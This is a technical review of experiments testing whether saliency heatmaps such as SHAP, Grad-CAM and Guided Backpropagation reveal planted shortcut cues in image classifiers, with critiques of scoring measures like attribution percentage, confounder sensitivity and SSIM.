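Both failures also occur outside the toy examples, in a commercial problem. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a network to tell genuine photographs in online product reviews from AI-generated ones. Its score on a standard measure of detection fell from 0.9999 out of 1 to 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to the file format of the real ones. The network had mostly learned to recognize traces of compression, an unplanted shortcut that extends over the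 whole image.

They then tested heatmaps on a repaired detector. For photographs with a local AI edit, they checked whether a heatmap's peak fell inside the edited area. It did 60.5% of the time for occlusion and 65% of the time for a plain edge filter, which doesn't use the detector at all. Fully generated photographs have no edited area, so they blurred the highlighted regions and compared the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. Eight of seventeen maps did better than random.

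Real evidence can therefore be less evenly spread than in the toy detectors, and some heatmaps do find the places that matter more. But the result depended on how regions were replaced. On an earlier version of the detector, the superpixel methods had an advantage when regions were blurred but did worse than other methods when regions were filled with their average color. None of the maps could show what kind of trace the detector had found, and Kuturin and colleagues would show users their preferred map as "a localiser, not an explanation".

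To find out what a classifier responds to, some researchers compute the gradient in units other than pixels. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) argue in *One Wave To Explain Them All* that pixels are poorly suited to this purpose, and use wavelets, which describe an image as detail of various sizes at various places. For the brightness detector, the gradient would be nonzero only for the coarsest layer, which holds the broad levels of light, and this would narrow down the cue considerably. For the blur detector, it would point to fine detail, though still mainly where fine detail remains. A tint would show up only if the color channels stayed separate.

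The units can also be properties of the whole picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists pixels, patches, superpixels and attributes that describe an image's general feeling as possible features for attribution. An engineer could define "orange cast" as one such feature, remove it from the entire image and record the change in the prediction. The engineer could then attribute that change directly to the orange cast, but would have to think of color before running the test.

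## How well do heatmaps mark a planted cue whose place is known?

Heatmaps get a fairer test when the cue fills only part of the image, because there is then a right place to highlight. Two groups ran this test on real networks. Their findings differ less than their conclusions, which diverge mostly because the groups scored the methods differently. Zhou and colleagues, who worked mostly with bird photographs, concluded that popular methods "mostly can't" identify the features a model depends on. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), which used chest X-rays, concluded that two of the six methods it tested can reliably expose a shortcut.

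### The attribution percentage

Zhou and colleagues measure how much of a heatmap's weight falls where the cue is or could have been. Write $s_i$ for the score of pixel $i$, $D$ for the number of pixels, and $F$ for the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any cue in the dataset could change. The attribution percentage is

$$\text{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}.$$

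Because of the absolute values, evidence against the predicted class counts as much as evidence for it.

A random heatmap scores about the percentage of the image that the region covers, so a score of 45% would be very good for a watermark zone that covers 5% of the image but close to chance for one that covers 40%.

The measure also penalizes faint noise heavily, especially when the region is small. Suppose the average pixel inside the region gets three times the weight of the average pixel outside. The attribution percentage is 67% if the region covers 40% of the picture, but only 14% if it covers 5%, because the many weak pixels outside add up. A viewer might see the contrast equally well in both.

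### Five cues and five methods

Zhou and colleagues wanted a hard task, so they trained a network on a standard collection of bird photographs and noted the four pairs of species it confused most. They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and used 1,000 for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. The classifier was ResNet-34, a common image network with 34 layers.

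Their five cues were blurred edges, a dimmed center, a stripe of shifted hue, a stripe of noise, and a watermark resembling a camera's file name ("IMG" followed by four random digits). In the main experiment, they assigned labels by coin toss and added the cue to every image of one class and none of the other.

The study tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP closely related to Integrated Gradients. GradientSHAP compares the photograph with many other images instead of a single black baseline. Here, those images were the 200 test photographs. Roughly half of them had the cue, so the comparison set contained examples of the difference that the network had learned.

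Of the 100 trained networks, 70 passed the accuracy check. A good heatmap for one of these networks should have an attribution percentage near 100, whatever the size of the region. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image.

That result is about halfway between chance and perfection. A pixel inside the region received roughly 3.3 times as much weight as one outside, but 31% of the weight still lay on pixels that had nothing to do with the label. The average also doesn't show the differences between cues, none of which was equally easy for all the methods.

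The other methods did worse. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most barely reached the random baseline, and some fell below it in some cases. The article gives that baseline as 50%, but in the experiments it was the region's share of the image, which varied between networks.

### Is 100% a fair target?

Coin-toss labels ensure that the pixels outside the region are useless for the task, though the network may still be sensitive to them. High accuracy limits how often those pixels change the network's answer, but they can still change its score without crossing the class boundary. Because the gradient measures changes in the score, it could be mathematically correct in putting weight on a bird's wing even though the wing never decides the answer.

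Zhou and colleagues anticipate this kind of defense. In their view, nobody disputes that each attribution method correctly computes some mathematical property of the model, but the step from that property to "this feature is important" needs justifying. An engineer who opens a heatmap to look for a watermark takes that step without thinking, and if a third or more of the weight is outside the watermark, the engineer may study the wing instead.

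This is a persuasive criticism of how people use heatmaps, but a weaker reason to treat every score below 100% as an error. A method that reaches 69% is clearly more useful than one that stays at chance. The harder problem for the methods is whether their scores change with the classifier's reliance on the cue.

### Following the network as it learns

Zhou and colleagues saved networks at intermediate stages of training and computed the attribution percentage for each. A network guesses at random before it learns the cue, and by the end of training it gets nearly everything right. Because the labels are random, only the cue can produce this improvement, so the weight on the cue should rise with accuracy.

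SHAP on the watermark showed the most consistent rise. For the other combinations of method and cue, the trend was very slight or very noisy. An engineer comparing two of these heatmaps could not have told which network used the cue more.

They found similar results when they varied reliance in another way. In 120 more networks, they raised the probability $r$ of keeping the true label from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which made the birds themselves increasingly useful. All the networks scored above 95%. By the Shapley calculation, the cue's share of the credit must be at least $1.5-r$, so it must be 100% at $r=0.5$ but can be as low as 50% at $r=1$.

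For the watermark, SHAP's attribution clearly fell as $r$ rose. The gradient's attribution also stayed near the predicted range, but only on images with the watermark. For blur, brightness, hue and noise, the attribution percentage barely changed with $r$ for any method.

A flat line can be correct, because a blurred edge may be so much easier to learn than the difference between two terns that the network doesn't use the birds even when they are informative. The cue's correct share is then 100% for every $r$. But a method that gives the cue much less than 100% at $r=0.5$ is wrong there by this standard, even if its line stays flat afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also used pairs of species that are easy to tell apart, such as the common tern and the fish crow, where the birds should have received a larger share, but they saw no clear difference. The networks may not have used the birds in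 either case, or the heatmaps may have been too insensitive to register the change.

The watermark is the exception in both experiments, and it is the only one of the five cues that adds a distinct object to the picture. The other four change sharpness, brightness, hue or noise. The methods followed these four poorly even though each occupied a region as well defined as the watermark's, so the lack of a clear location can't explain the poor results.

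### Faint and obvious cues

Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks in which the cue's region stayed the same and only how noticeable the cue was changed. Each network was trained with one of five strengths. The watermark's letters ranged from 7 to 15 pixels, the center was darkened by 0.1 to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the noise replaced between 2% and 10% of the pixels in its stripe.

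If a classifier uses a cue, the cue's visibility shouldn't affect how much weight an explanation gives it, since a classifier that depends on tiny letters depends on them just as much as one that depends on large letters. SHAP tended to give more weight to more visible cues, while the weight from LIME and Grad-CAM stayed roughly constant. With the gradient, attribution moved in different directions depending on whether the cue was present.

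SHAP's behavior is a drawback because people need the most help with faint cues. An engineer can spot a large watermark by looking through the training images, but might never notice that one hospital's scans are slightly darker. SHAP's behavior also suggests that a heatmap might mark a planted cue partly because the cue stands out to the eye. Clark and colleagues raise this objection to attribution methods in general, and question the usual assumption that a strongly highlighted feature must be informative for the task.

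### When the evidence is a missing mark

Half of the bird photographs had no cue. A correct heatmap of such a photograph would highlight the place where the cue could have been, so Zhou and colleagues report the attribution percentage separately for the two classes.

According to MIT News, all the methods were better at detecting a cue than at detecting its absence, which makes it harder for people to trust a model's negative predictions. For example, a classifier might clear patients of cancer because their scans lack the cancer center's timestamp. To reveal this, the heatmap would have to highlight the blank corner where the timestamp would be, and a doctor might well dismiss that as noise.

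The choice of comparison image also matters here. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes the classifier's output to differences between the photograph and a black image, and a missing watermark is not one of those differences. GradientSHAP compares an unmarked photograph with some marked ones, so in principle it can give credit to the missing watermark, but it did not do so well enough to be an exception to the general pattern.

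### A trial run before the real one

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a model with a known cue before trusting it on a model whose cues are unknown. A hospital worried about timestamps could add them to scans that have none, reassign the labels so that only the timestamp predicts them, train a network, and check whether its preferred heatmap method highlights the timestamp. If the method misses the timestamp, the hospital has little reason to trust it when it shows nothing suspicious on the real classifier.

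The advice is sound, but passing such a trial is evidence only about similar cues. The methods followed the watermark more closely than the other cues, so a hospital that tested a method with a timestamp would be overconfident if it then relied on that method to find differences in brightness between scanners. The trial should use the kind of cue the engineer fears, at about the strength it would have in practice, and include images without the cue. Zhou and colleagues also caution that planted cues make images somewhat artificial, and that the methods' faults may be less severe on natural data.

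### Chest X-rays with tags, lines and occlusions

Sun and colleagues studied one diagnosis, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They planted three localized cues modeled on real artifacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray equipment can cause, and a slanting occlusion across the lower part of the image.

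Each cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the images with an enlarged heart, and never in the others. The images kept their true diagnoses, unlike in the bird experiments. At 20%, the cue is about as common as the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on horse pictures, and the network still has to rely on the heart in most cases. Classification improved steadily as the cue became more common and was almost perfect at 100%.

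They scored the heatmaps in two ways. **Confounder sensitivity** takes the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution and asks what fraction of the cue's pixels they include:

$$\text{CS}=\frac{\text{number of cue pixels among the top 10\%}}{\text{number of cue pixels}}.$$

It should be near 0 for the network that never saw the cue in training, and should rise as the cue becomes more common.

The other score is the correlation between two heatmaps of the same X-ray, one made with the tag present and one without it. If adding the tag changes the diagnosis, it should change the explanation too, so the correlation should be low for a network that relies on the tag and high for the network trained without it. The score doesn't measure whether the heatmap changes in the right place. A method with a lot of randomness could also get a low correlation because no two of its heatmaps are alike, but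 then its correlation would be low for the network trained without the tag as well.

Sun and colleagues scored only images on which adding or removing the cue flipped the diagnosis, and at most 100 of them per evaluation. This image-by-image version of the spurious score is the best feature of the design, because a heatmap that doesn't mark the cue on these images leaves out something that changed the diagnosis.

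But the rule leaves out every image on which the cue pushed the network toward a diagnosis without changing its answer. Some results at 100% are missing because no image met the condition, which is odd, since a network trained on such data should depend on the cue the most. The 0% network is meant to be the one that doesn't rely on the cue, yet the rule as stated admits only images on which the cue changed that network's answer too. An occlusion can change the answer by hiding part of the heart. A heatmap that highlights the occlusion may then be right, but it would count as a false alarm.

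### What the X-ray heatmaps showed

The team applied Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation to ResNet-50, a standard network. Gifsplanation generates altered versions of the X-ray to show what would change the diagnosis. The sixth method, Attri-Net, is a classifier with built-in explanations.

The gradient-based methods generally did poorly, and SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. Guided Backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the network had learned the cue. Yang and Kim had already seen this with pasted dogs, which the method outlined for every network.

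SHAP marked the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues attribute this to size, since a superpixel is likely to cover all of the small tag. A long, thin line is a bad fit for patches. If a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray is divided into 32-by-32-pixel patches, a line from top to bottom passes through a column of ten patches, which makes up 10% of the image. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so marking a single line would fill the whole top 10%. With three lines in separate columns, at most a third of their pixels could fall within it.

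With the occlusion, the cue's size limits the score. If a cue covers 20% of the image, the top 10% of the heatmap can contain at most half of it, so even a perfect heatmap would score only 0.5. Scores for cues of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and a low score doesn't always mean that the method highlighted the wrong place.

In the example images with bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could recognize. It also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart, whereas SHAP tended to mark only the cue. Both kinds of heatmap may be accurate, because they describe different classifiers, and Attri-Net may have used the heart more than ResNet-50 did.

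### Explanations built into the classifier

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe how the built-in explanations come about. For each disease $c$, a generator network draws a map $M_c(x)$ of the changes that would make the X-ray $x$ look as if the patient did not have the disease:

$$\hat{x}=x+M_c(x).$$

Another network learns to tell these altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, so the generator has to make convincing changes. A sick patient's X-ray needs large changes and a healthy patient's needs almost none. The classifier then uses only a coarse version of the map, reduced from 320 by 320 pixels to 10 by 10 cells. It multiplies each cell by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The explanation is the map multiplied by those weights, so it shows the values the classifier adds up.

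Such a system is very likely to reveal a planted tag. If tags occur only on X-rays with an enlarged heart, the generator must erase the tag to produce a convincing normal X-ray, and the erasure shows up in the map.

Averaged over the whole training set, these maps serve as a general explanation of the model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues put the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the X-rays with an enlarged heart, and the average map for that diagnosis had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747. The text was legible in that map. It was also faintly visible in the average map for edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, although nobody had planted it for that diagnosis. The team suggests this is because the two conditions often occur together.

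They then added a penalty during training for weight outside the center of the image. The sensitivity fell to 0.002.

The average map behind the 0.747 figure shows how the generator would change the images, before the classifier applies its weights. The generator has to remove the tag whenever the tag distinguishes sick from healthy X-rays in the data, so the map could show that a misleading correlation exists even if the classifier gave it little weight. This is not a drawback for someone checking a dataset, and Sun and colleagues mention possible bias in the data as one of the things the method can reveal. The 2023 scores are stronger evidence of reliance than 0.747, because they come from images on which the diagnosis flipped.

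The transparency is also limited because the last step is a simple sum, but the map comes from a deep network, and the sum doesn't show why the map looks as it does. The team's experiments suggest that readable maps come more from the extra training goals than from the architecture. When they trained Attri-Net for classification alone, it was almost as accurate on another X-ray collection as the full version (0.756 against 0.774, where 1 is perfect), but its maps looked very different. On a test of whether the explanation singles out the one sick patient among four X-rays, where chance is 0.25, the classification-only version scored 0.436 and the full version 0.965.

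Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast with text. They altered beer reviews so that only the articles "a" and "the" predicted the label. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the weight in attention scores, which many people read as a sign of which words a network relies on. But nearly all the models that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone picked out the articles almost perfectly. When the reviews also contained articles that had no connection to the label, these models sometimes selected those too.

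Restricting what the classifier can use seems to help, but only for people willing to build a new classifier. Attri-Net can't explain a finished ResNet-50, for example. The 2023 comparison also comes from some of Attri-Net's developers.

### Why one study sounds negative and the other positive

Zhou and colleagues wanted nearly all of the weight on the cue, for every kind of cue, while Sun and colleagues wanted the cue to be among the most highlighted pixels. Sun and colleagues did not penalize weight elsewhere because a network trained on true labels may also be using the heart.

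The two scores can be far apart. In an invented example, an image has 10,000 pixels and a tag covers 100 of them, so the top 10% is 1,000 pixels.

| Heatmap | Attribution percentage | Confounder sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1% | 0.1 |
| Equal weight on the tag and 900 other pixels, none elsewhere | 10% | 1.0 |
| Nearly all weight on 20 of the tag's pixels, traces on 980 pixels outside the tag | Nearly 100% | 0.2 |

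The heatmap in the middle row is perfect by the X-ray study's standard but poor by the bird study's. The opposite is true of the heatmap in the bottom row, although most people would probably find the tag more easily with that one.

The studies also differ in what they gave the heatmaps to do.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Random in the main test | True diagnoses |
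| Cues | Watermark, blur, dimming, hue shift, noise | Tag, bright lines, occlusion |
| Share of one class with the cue | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Version of SHAP | Gradients, with other photographs for comparison | Hiding of superpixels |
| Images scored | With and without the cue | Those whose diagnosis the cue flips |
| Weight outside the cue | Lowers the score | No penalty in confounder sensitivity |

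The X-ray study didn't test blur or hue shifts, the tasks on which heatmaps did worst with the bird images. Confounder sensitivity counts the pixels of a cue, so it can't measure whether a heatmap marks the place where a cue is missing.

SHAP did best among the methods for ordinary networks in both studies, but each study tested a different version of it. The two versions share a name and an underlying theory but little else. The one that did well on birds uses gradients, and gradient methods did poorly on X-rays. The X-ray study's version hides patches of the image, which is why it had trouble with thin lines. Sun and colleagues advise people who check existing networks to prefer SHAP, but neither study tested the other's version, so that advice could refer to either of two tools with different weaknesses.

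The two studies' results are compatible where their tasks overlap. In both, the best methods responded to a small text mark, performance dropped with other cues, and no method for explaining an ordinary network handled every cue well. Either study is modestly encouraging for someone worried only about text tags. Only the bird study tested changes in sharpness, brightness, hue or noise, and the results were mostly discouraging even though each change had a definite location. Neither study tested a cue that covers the whole image.

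### Later tests with known answers

Newer experiments have not produced an agreed ranking of methods. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) compares them on brain scans where the correct answer is a property of a known region, such as its thickness or brightness. SmoothGrad, which SHAP had outperformed on birds, gave consistently good explanations. Grad-CAM failed to locate the right region, and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that found the horse tag, highlighted irrelevant places. The paper attributes the failures to differences between brain scans and the natural photographs for which these tools were designed, which is another reason to do the trial run on the kind of image one actually uses.

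Small patches are again comparatively easy for heatmaps to mark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch on training photographs of dogs, raising the share that carried it from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and more of the highlighted area fell on the patch. Zhou and colleagues had looked for the same increase with reliance and saw it most clearly with SHAP on the watermark. Unlike their heatmaps, the ones here mark the parts of a training image that influenced the error.

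Instead of reading heatmaps one at a time, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, combine them across the whole test set. They divide every image into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all the images. They do this for three networks: the suspect network, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to recognize the suspected shortcut itself, such as a patient's sex. If the suspect network ranks the regions as the shortcut network does, and the balanced network doesn't, that is a sign that the suspect network relies on the shortcut.

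Comparing networks in this way solves part of the problem with the attribution percentage, because it can discount scattered weight that all three heatmaps share and that is unrelated to the shortcut. Achara and colleagues report that their correlations vary with the strength of the link between shortcut and label in the training data, and can distinguish localized shortcuts from diffuse ones. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, because two networks may use the same regions for different reasons. Their method needs no outline of the cue, but researchers must still suspect a particular attribute and have labels for it before they can train the third network.

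## Can heatmaps reveal a shortcut that nobody is looking for?

Researchers who score a heatmap against a planted cue know what they are looking for, but an engineer who receives a finished classifier may not. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around such an engineer. In their example, the engineer has to check a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays before a hospital uses it, and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag.

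Adebayo and colleagues hoped to resolve a conflict in earlier work. Demonstrations such as the wolves in the snow suggested that explanations expose shortcuts, yet in several experiments people had trouble finding shortcuts even when given explanations. They suspected that prior knowledge explained the conflicting results, because many of the successes involved a cue that someone already knew about or suspected.

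### Three comparisons

The study covers the five-stage hand X-rays, the five-grade knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case the planted cue was a tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The team trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, used the spurious score to confirm which ones relied on a cue, and averaged the results. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backpropagation, which had all ranked near the top in the team's 2020 test with background shortcuts.

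They defined three measures, plus a variant of the third. Each is the similarity between two heatmaps, and the measures differ in which model and which image the heatmaps come from.

| Measure | First heatmap | Second heatmap | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, image with the cue | Correct map, with weight only on the cue | The method finds the cue |
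| Cause for concern | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | The method gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, same image | A normal model looks like a spurious one |
| False alarm against the correct map | Normal model, image with the cue | Correct map for the spurious model | The method marks a cue the model doesn't use |

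The known-signal score models the case where an engineer knows about the tag and looks at X-rays that have it. The cause-for-concern score models the case where the engineer doesn't know about the tag and sees only X-rays without it. Despite its name, a high cause-for-concern score means the engineer has little reason for concern, because the spurious model's heatmaps look like a normal model's.

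### What the similarity score measures

All four scores use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which engineers developed to compare pictures. It compares the two heatmaps, $A$ and $B$, one small window at a time. Write $\mu$ for the mean value in a window, $\sigma^2$ for the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ for the covariance, which is high when the two heatmaps are bright and dark in the same places. The usual formula is

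$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}.$$

The $\mu$ terms compare brightness, and the $\sigma$ terms compare contrast and pattern. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, they are normally 0.0001 and 0.0009. The final score is the average over all windows.

Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They justify this scale with the scores of unrelated images, which were below 0.00023 for two images of random noise and below 0.005 for natural images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an earlier paper led by Adebayo, also found values near zero between gradient heatmaps and random noise.

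But SSIM has no fixed chance level. Suppose two heatmaps consist of unrelated noise around the same shade of gray. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, their SSIM is about 0.005. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the variances are small compared with $c_2$ and the SSIM rises to about 0.82, although the heatmaps are still unrelated. In a toy experiment, Cardozo and colleagues applied the three measures to heatmaps of pure noise and got scores between 0.97 and 1.00.

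Empty areas also count as agreement. If both heatmaps are black in a window, the formula gives exactly 1. If the correct map is a white tag on a black background and the tag covers 2% of the image, a completely black heatmap would score almost 0.98 even though it marks nothing. A single score is therefore hard to interpret, and comparing scores with the same target is more informative.

### Images with the tag

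The scores for the hand X-rays are as follows.

| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: false alarm against the correct map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
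| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the first row that heatmaps can mark a tag when the user knows about it. Guided Backpropagation did best, which they note contradicts earlier findings. It scored 0.76 on the knee X-rays, while the other three methods scored about 0.5.

The second row weakens this conclusion. Normal models don't rely on the tag, but their heatmaps still score 0.46 to 0.61 when compared with the same correct map. Only the difference between the first two rows can be due to reliance on the tag. That difference is 0.09 for the gradient and about 0.2 for Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

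For the dog photographs, the difference nearly disappears.

| Dog breeds | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag: false alarm against the correct map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
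| Blur: false alarm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

With the gradient, the normal models' heatmaps resembled the correct map more than the spurious models' did (0.76 against 0.71), which is the wrong direction. The standard errors are about 0.01, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, 0.03 and 0.02, are about the size of their standard errors. Only Guided Backpropagation showed a clear difference in the right direction, and it was just 0.07.

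Adebayo and colleagues take the high scores of normal models as a sign that the methods mark the tag whether or not the model uses it. That would be a serious fault, consistent with Yang and Kim's findings for Guided Backpropagation. But some of these high scores could come from shared black areas, because a heatmap that is dark nearly everywhere resembles a small white tag on black even if it doesn't highlight the tag.

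The scores can't distinguish between these two explanations. Under either one, a known-signal score of 0.7 or 0.8 is poor evidence that a method has detected reliance, since a model without any reliance can score about the same. A fairer check for false alarms would measure how much of the normal model's heatmap falls on the tag, as the attribution percentage does.

The plain false-alarm score, which compares the two models' heatmaps with each other, is even less specific. Two heatmaps of a tagged hand may be alike because both mark the tag or both mark the wrist.

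### Images with the blur

The known-signal scores for the blurred background were 0.13 to 0.21 on hands, 0.13 to 0.31 on knees and 0.29 to 0.35 on dogs. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods have trouble with blur even when the user knows about it. They call the tag and the stripes "visible" cues and the blur a "non-visible" one, although a person comparing the images could see the blur.

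Part of the drop from 0.65 or more to about 0.2 on the hand X-rays may come from the size of the cue. For the tag, the correct map is almost entirely black, while for the blur it is white everywhere except on the hand. Gradient heatmaps are speckled, and SSIM penalizes speckle heavily when the target is a plain white area.

Suppose a hand fills 30% of an X-ray, and a heatmap puts all its weight on the blurred background, as it should. Within the background, the speckled values have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical window there scores about 0.03:

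$$\frac{2(0.2)(1)+0.0001}{0.2^2+1^2+0.0001}\times\frac{0.0009}{0.1^2+0.0009}\approx 0.38\times0.08\approx0.03.$$

The black area over the hand scores 1, so the whole heatmap scores roughly $0.3+0.7\times0.03\approx0.32$. On the study's scale this is weak similarity, even though all the weight is in the right place. An equally speckled heatmap with all its weight on a tag that covers 2% of the image would score about 0.98.

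The measured scores for hands were below 0.32, which suggests that the real heatmaps did put weight on the hand, as the toy blur detector's gradient would, but this estimate depends on invented figures. Zhou and colleagues provide better support for the conclusion about blur, because they measured where the weight fell and also found that heatmaps followed blur poorly.

There is also an inconsistency within the paper. Its appendix has a separate table for the hand X-rays with blur, where a row headed "SISM-GT" has these values:

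| Hand X-rays with blur | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, main blur table | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| "SISM-GT", separate table | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The paper doesn't define the heading. If it means a spurious input and a spurious model compared with the ground truth, both rows should measure the same thing, but they don't match or even rank the methods in the same order. Guided Backpropagation is last in one row and first in the other.

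The conclusion depends on which row is right. If the higher figures are correct, the methods appear to mark blur about as well as the tag, whose scores in the corresponding appendix row range from 0.62 to 0.92. The paper's text follows the lower figures, which agree with the low scores for knees and dogs. But the paper doesn't reconcile the two tables, so its exact scores for blur deserve less trust than its scores for the tag.

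The stripe results have a similar problem. Adebayo and colleagues write that they resembled the results for the tag, but the only stripe figures are in another table with the "SISM-GT" heading, where they range from 0.59 to 0.89 for hands.

### Do images without the cue give no warning?

The paper's heatmap evidence on unknown shortcuts, the subject of its title, is mainly the cause-for-concern score. Adebayo and colleagues write that the methods give no indication of the tag or the stripes when the engineer doesn't know about these shortcuts and sees only images without them.

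On untagged hands, Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps for spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.75, so an engineer would have seen little difference between them.

For the other three methods, the tag scores range from 0.32 to 0.42 across all three datasets, and nearly all of them count as weak similarity on the paper's scale. A low score means, by definition, that the two models' heatmaps differ, which might have alerted someone. By the same logic, blur should have given more warning than the tag, because its scores for these methods on hands were even lower, at 0.24 to 0.29. Yet the paper concludes that all the methods struggle with blur.

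Whether 0.37 is low depends on how similar the heatmaps of two normal models are. If two normal models typically score 0.9, 0.37 is a strong sign that something is different about the spurious model. If they also score 0.37, this measure doesn't detect the shortcut. The paper doesn't report this comparison, though the five normal networks form ten pairs that could have been compared without further training.

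Other studies suggest that the normal pairs would have scored low too. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained two networks of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared their heatmaps of the same test images. The similarity was 0.16 for the gradient and 0.27 for Integrated Gradients. It was about the same for two published networks of that design that differed in their training procedure.

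Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, did this with chest X-rays. They trained two copies of a network from different random starting points for each of two tasks, detecting a collapsed lung and detecting pneumonia. They also paired heatmaps at random from a single network to see how similar two heatmaps are when they share only the method and the network.

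| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious and normal model, same untagged hand (Adebayo and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Two ordinary models, same photograph (Ye and Farnia) | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.27 | – |
| Two ordinary models, same chest X-ray: collapsed lung / pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) | – | 0.18 / 0.27 | – | – |
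| One model, random pairs of heatmaps: collapsed lung / pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.36 / 0.30 |

With SmoothGrad, heatmaps of the same X-ray from two networks were less alike than random pairs of heatmaps from one network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma study, used correlation instead of SSIM and also found little agreement between retrained networks. For two of its four network designs, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25.

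These results make the paper's conclusion more plausible, but for a reason the paper doesn't give. Retraining alone seems to change gradient heatmaps so much that a score of 0.37 is unremarkable. An engineer who noticed that the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal model differ would have no reason to blame a shortcut, because the heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much.

The comparison is rough, however. Hand X-rays have large dark areas that could raise the similarity of any two heatmaps. Arun and colleagues also kept the positive and negative signs in their heatmaps, while the gradient maps in the 2022 study use absolute values. Settling the question would require comparing heatmaps from pairs of normal models trained on the same hand X-rays.

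Even with that baseline, the measure would miss the most useful kind of warning. As with a missing watermark, a correct heatmap of an untagged hand might highlight the empty spot where the tag would be, and an engineer might well wonder why an empty corner matters. But if that spot covers 2% of the image and the two models' heatmaps are identical elsewhere, their similarity is still about 0.98, which would count as no warning.

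The comparison also requires a normal model, but the engineer in the example has only one network and has to judge whether its heatmaps look odd without any others to compare them with. Even a normal model may be unsound. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that they ruled out reliance on only the three planted cues, so their normal models could rely on others in the data.

### An unknown cue can still be in the picture

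The cause-for-concern score combines two conditions that don't always occur together: the engineer doesn't know about the cue, and the images she inspects don't contain it. If her test images come from the same source as the training data, about the same share of pre-puberty hands will have the tag as in training, which in this study was all of them. She would soon see a tagged hand, and its heatmap might highlight the letters, much as heatmaps revealed the source tag on the horse pictures.

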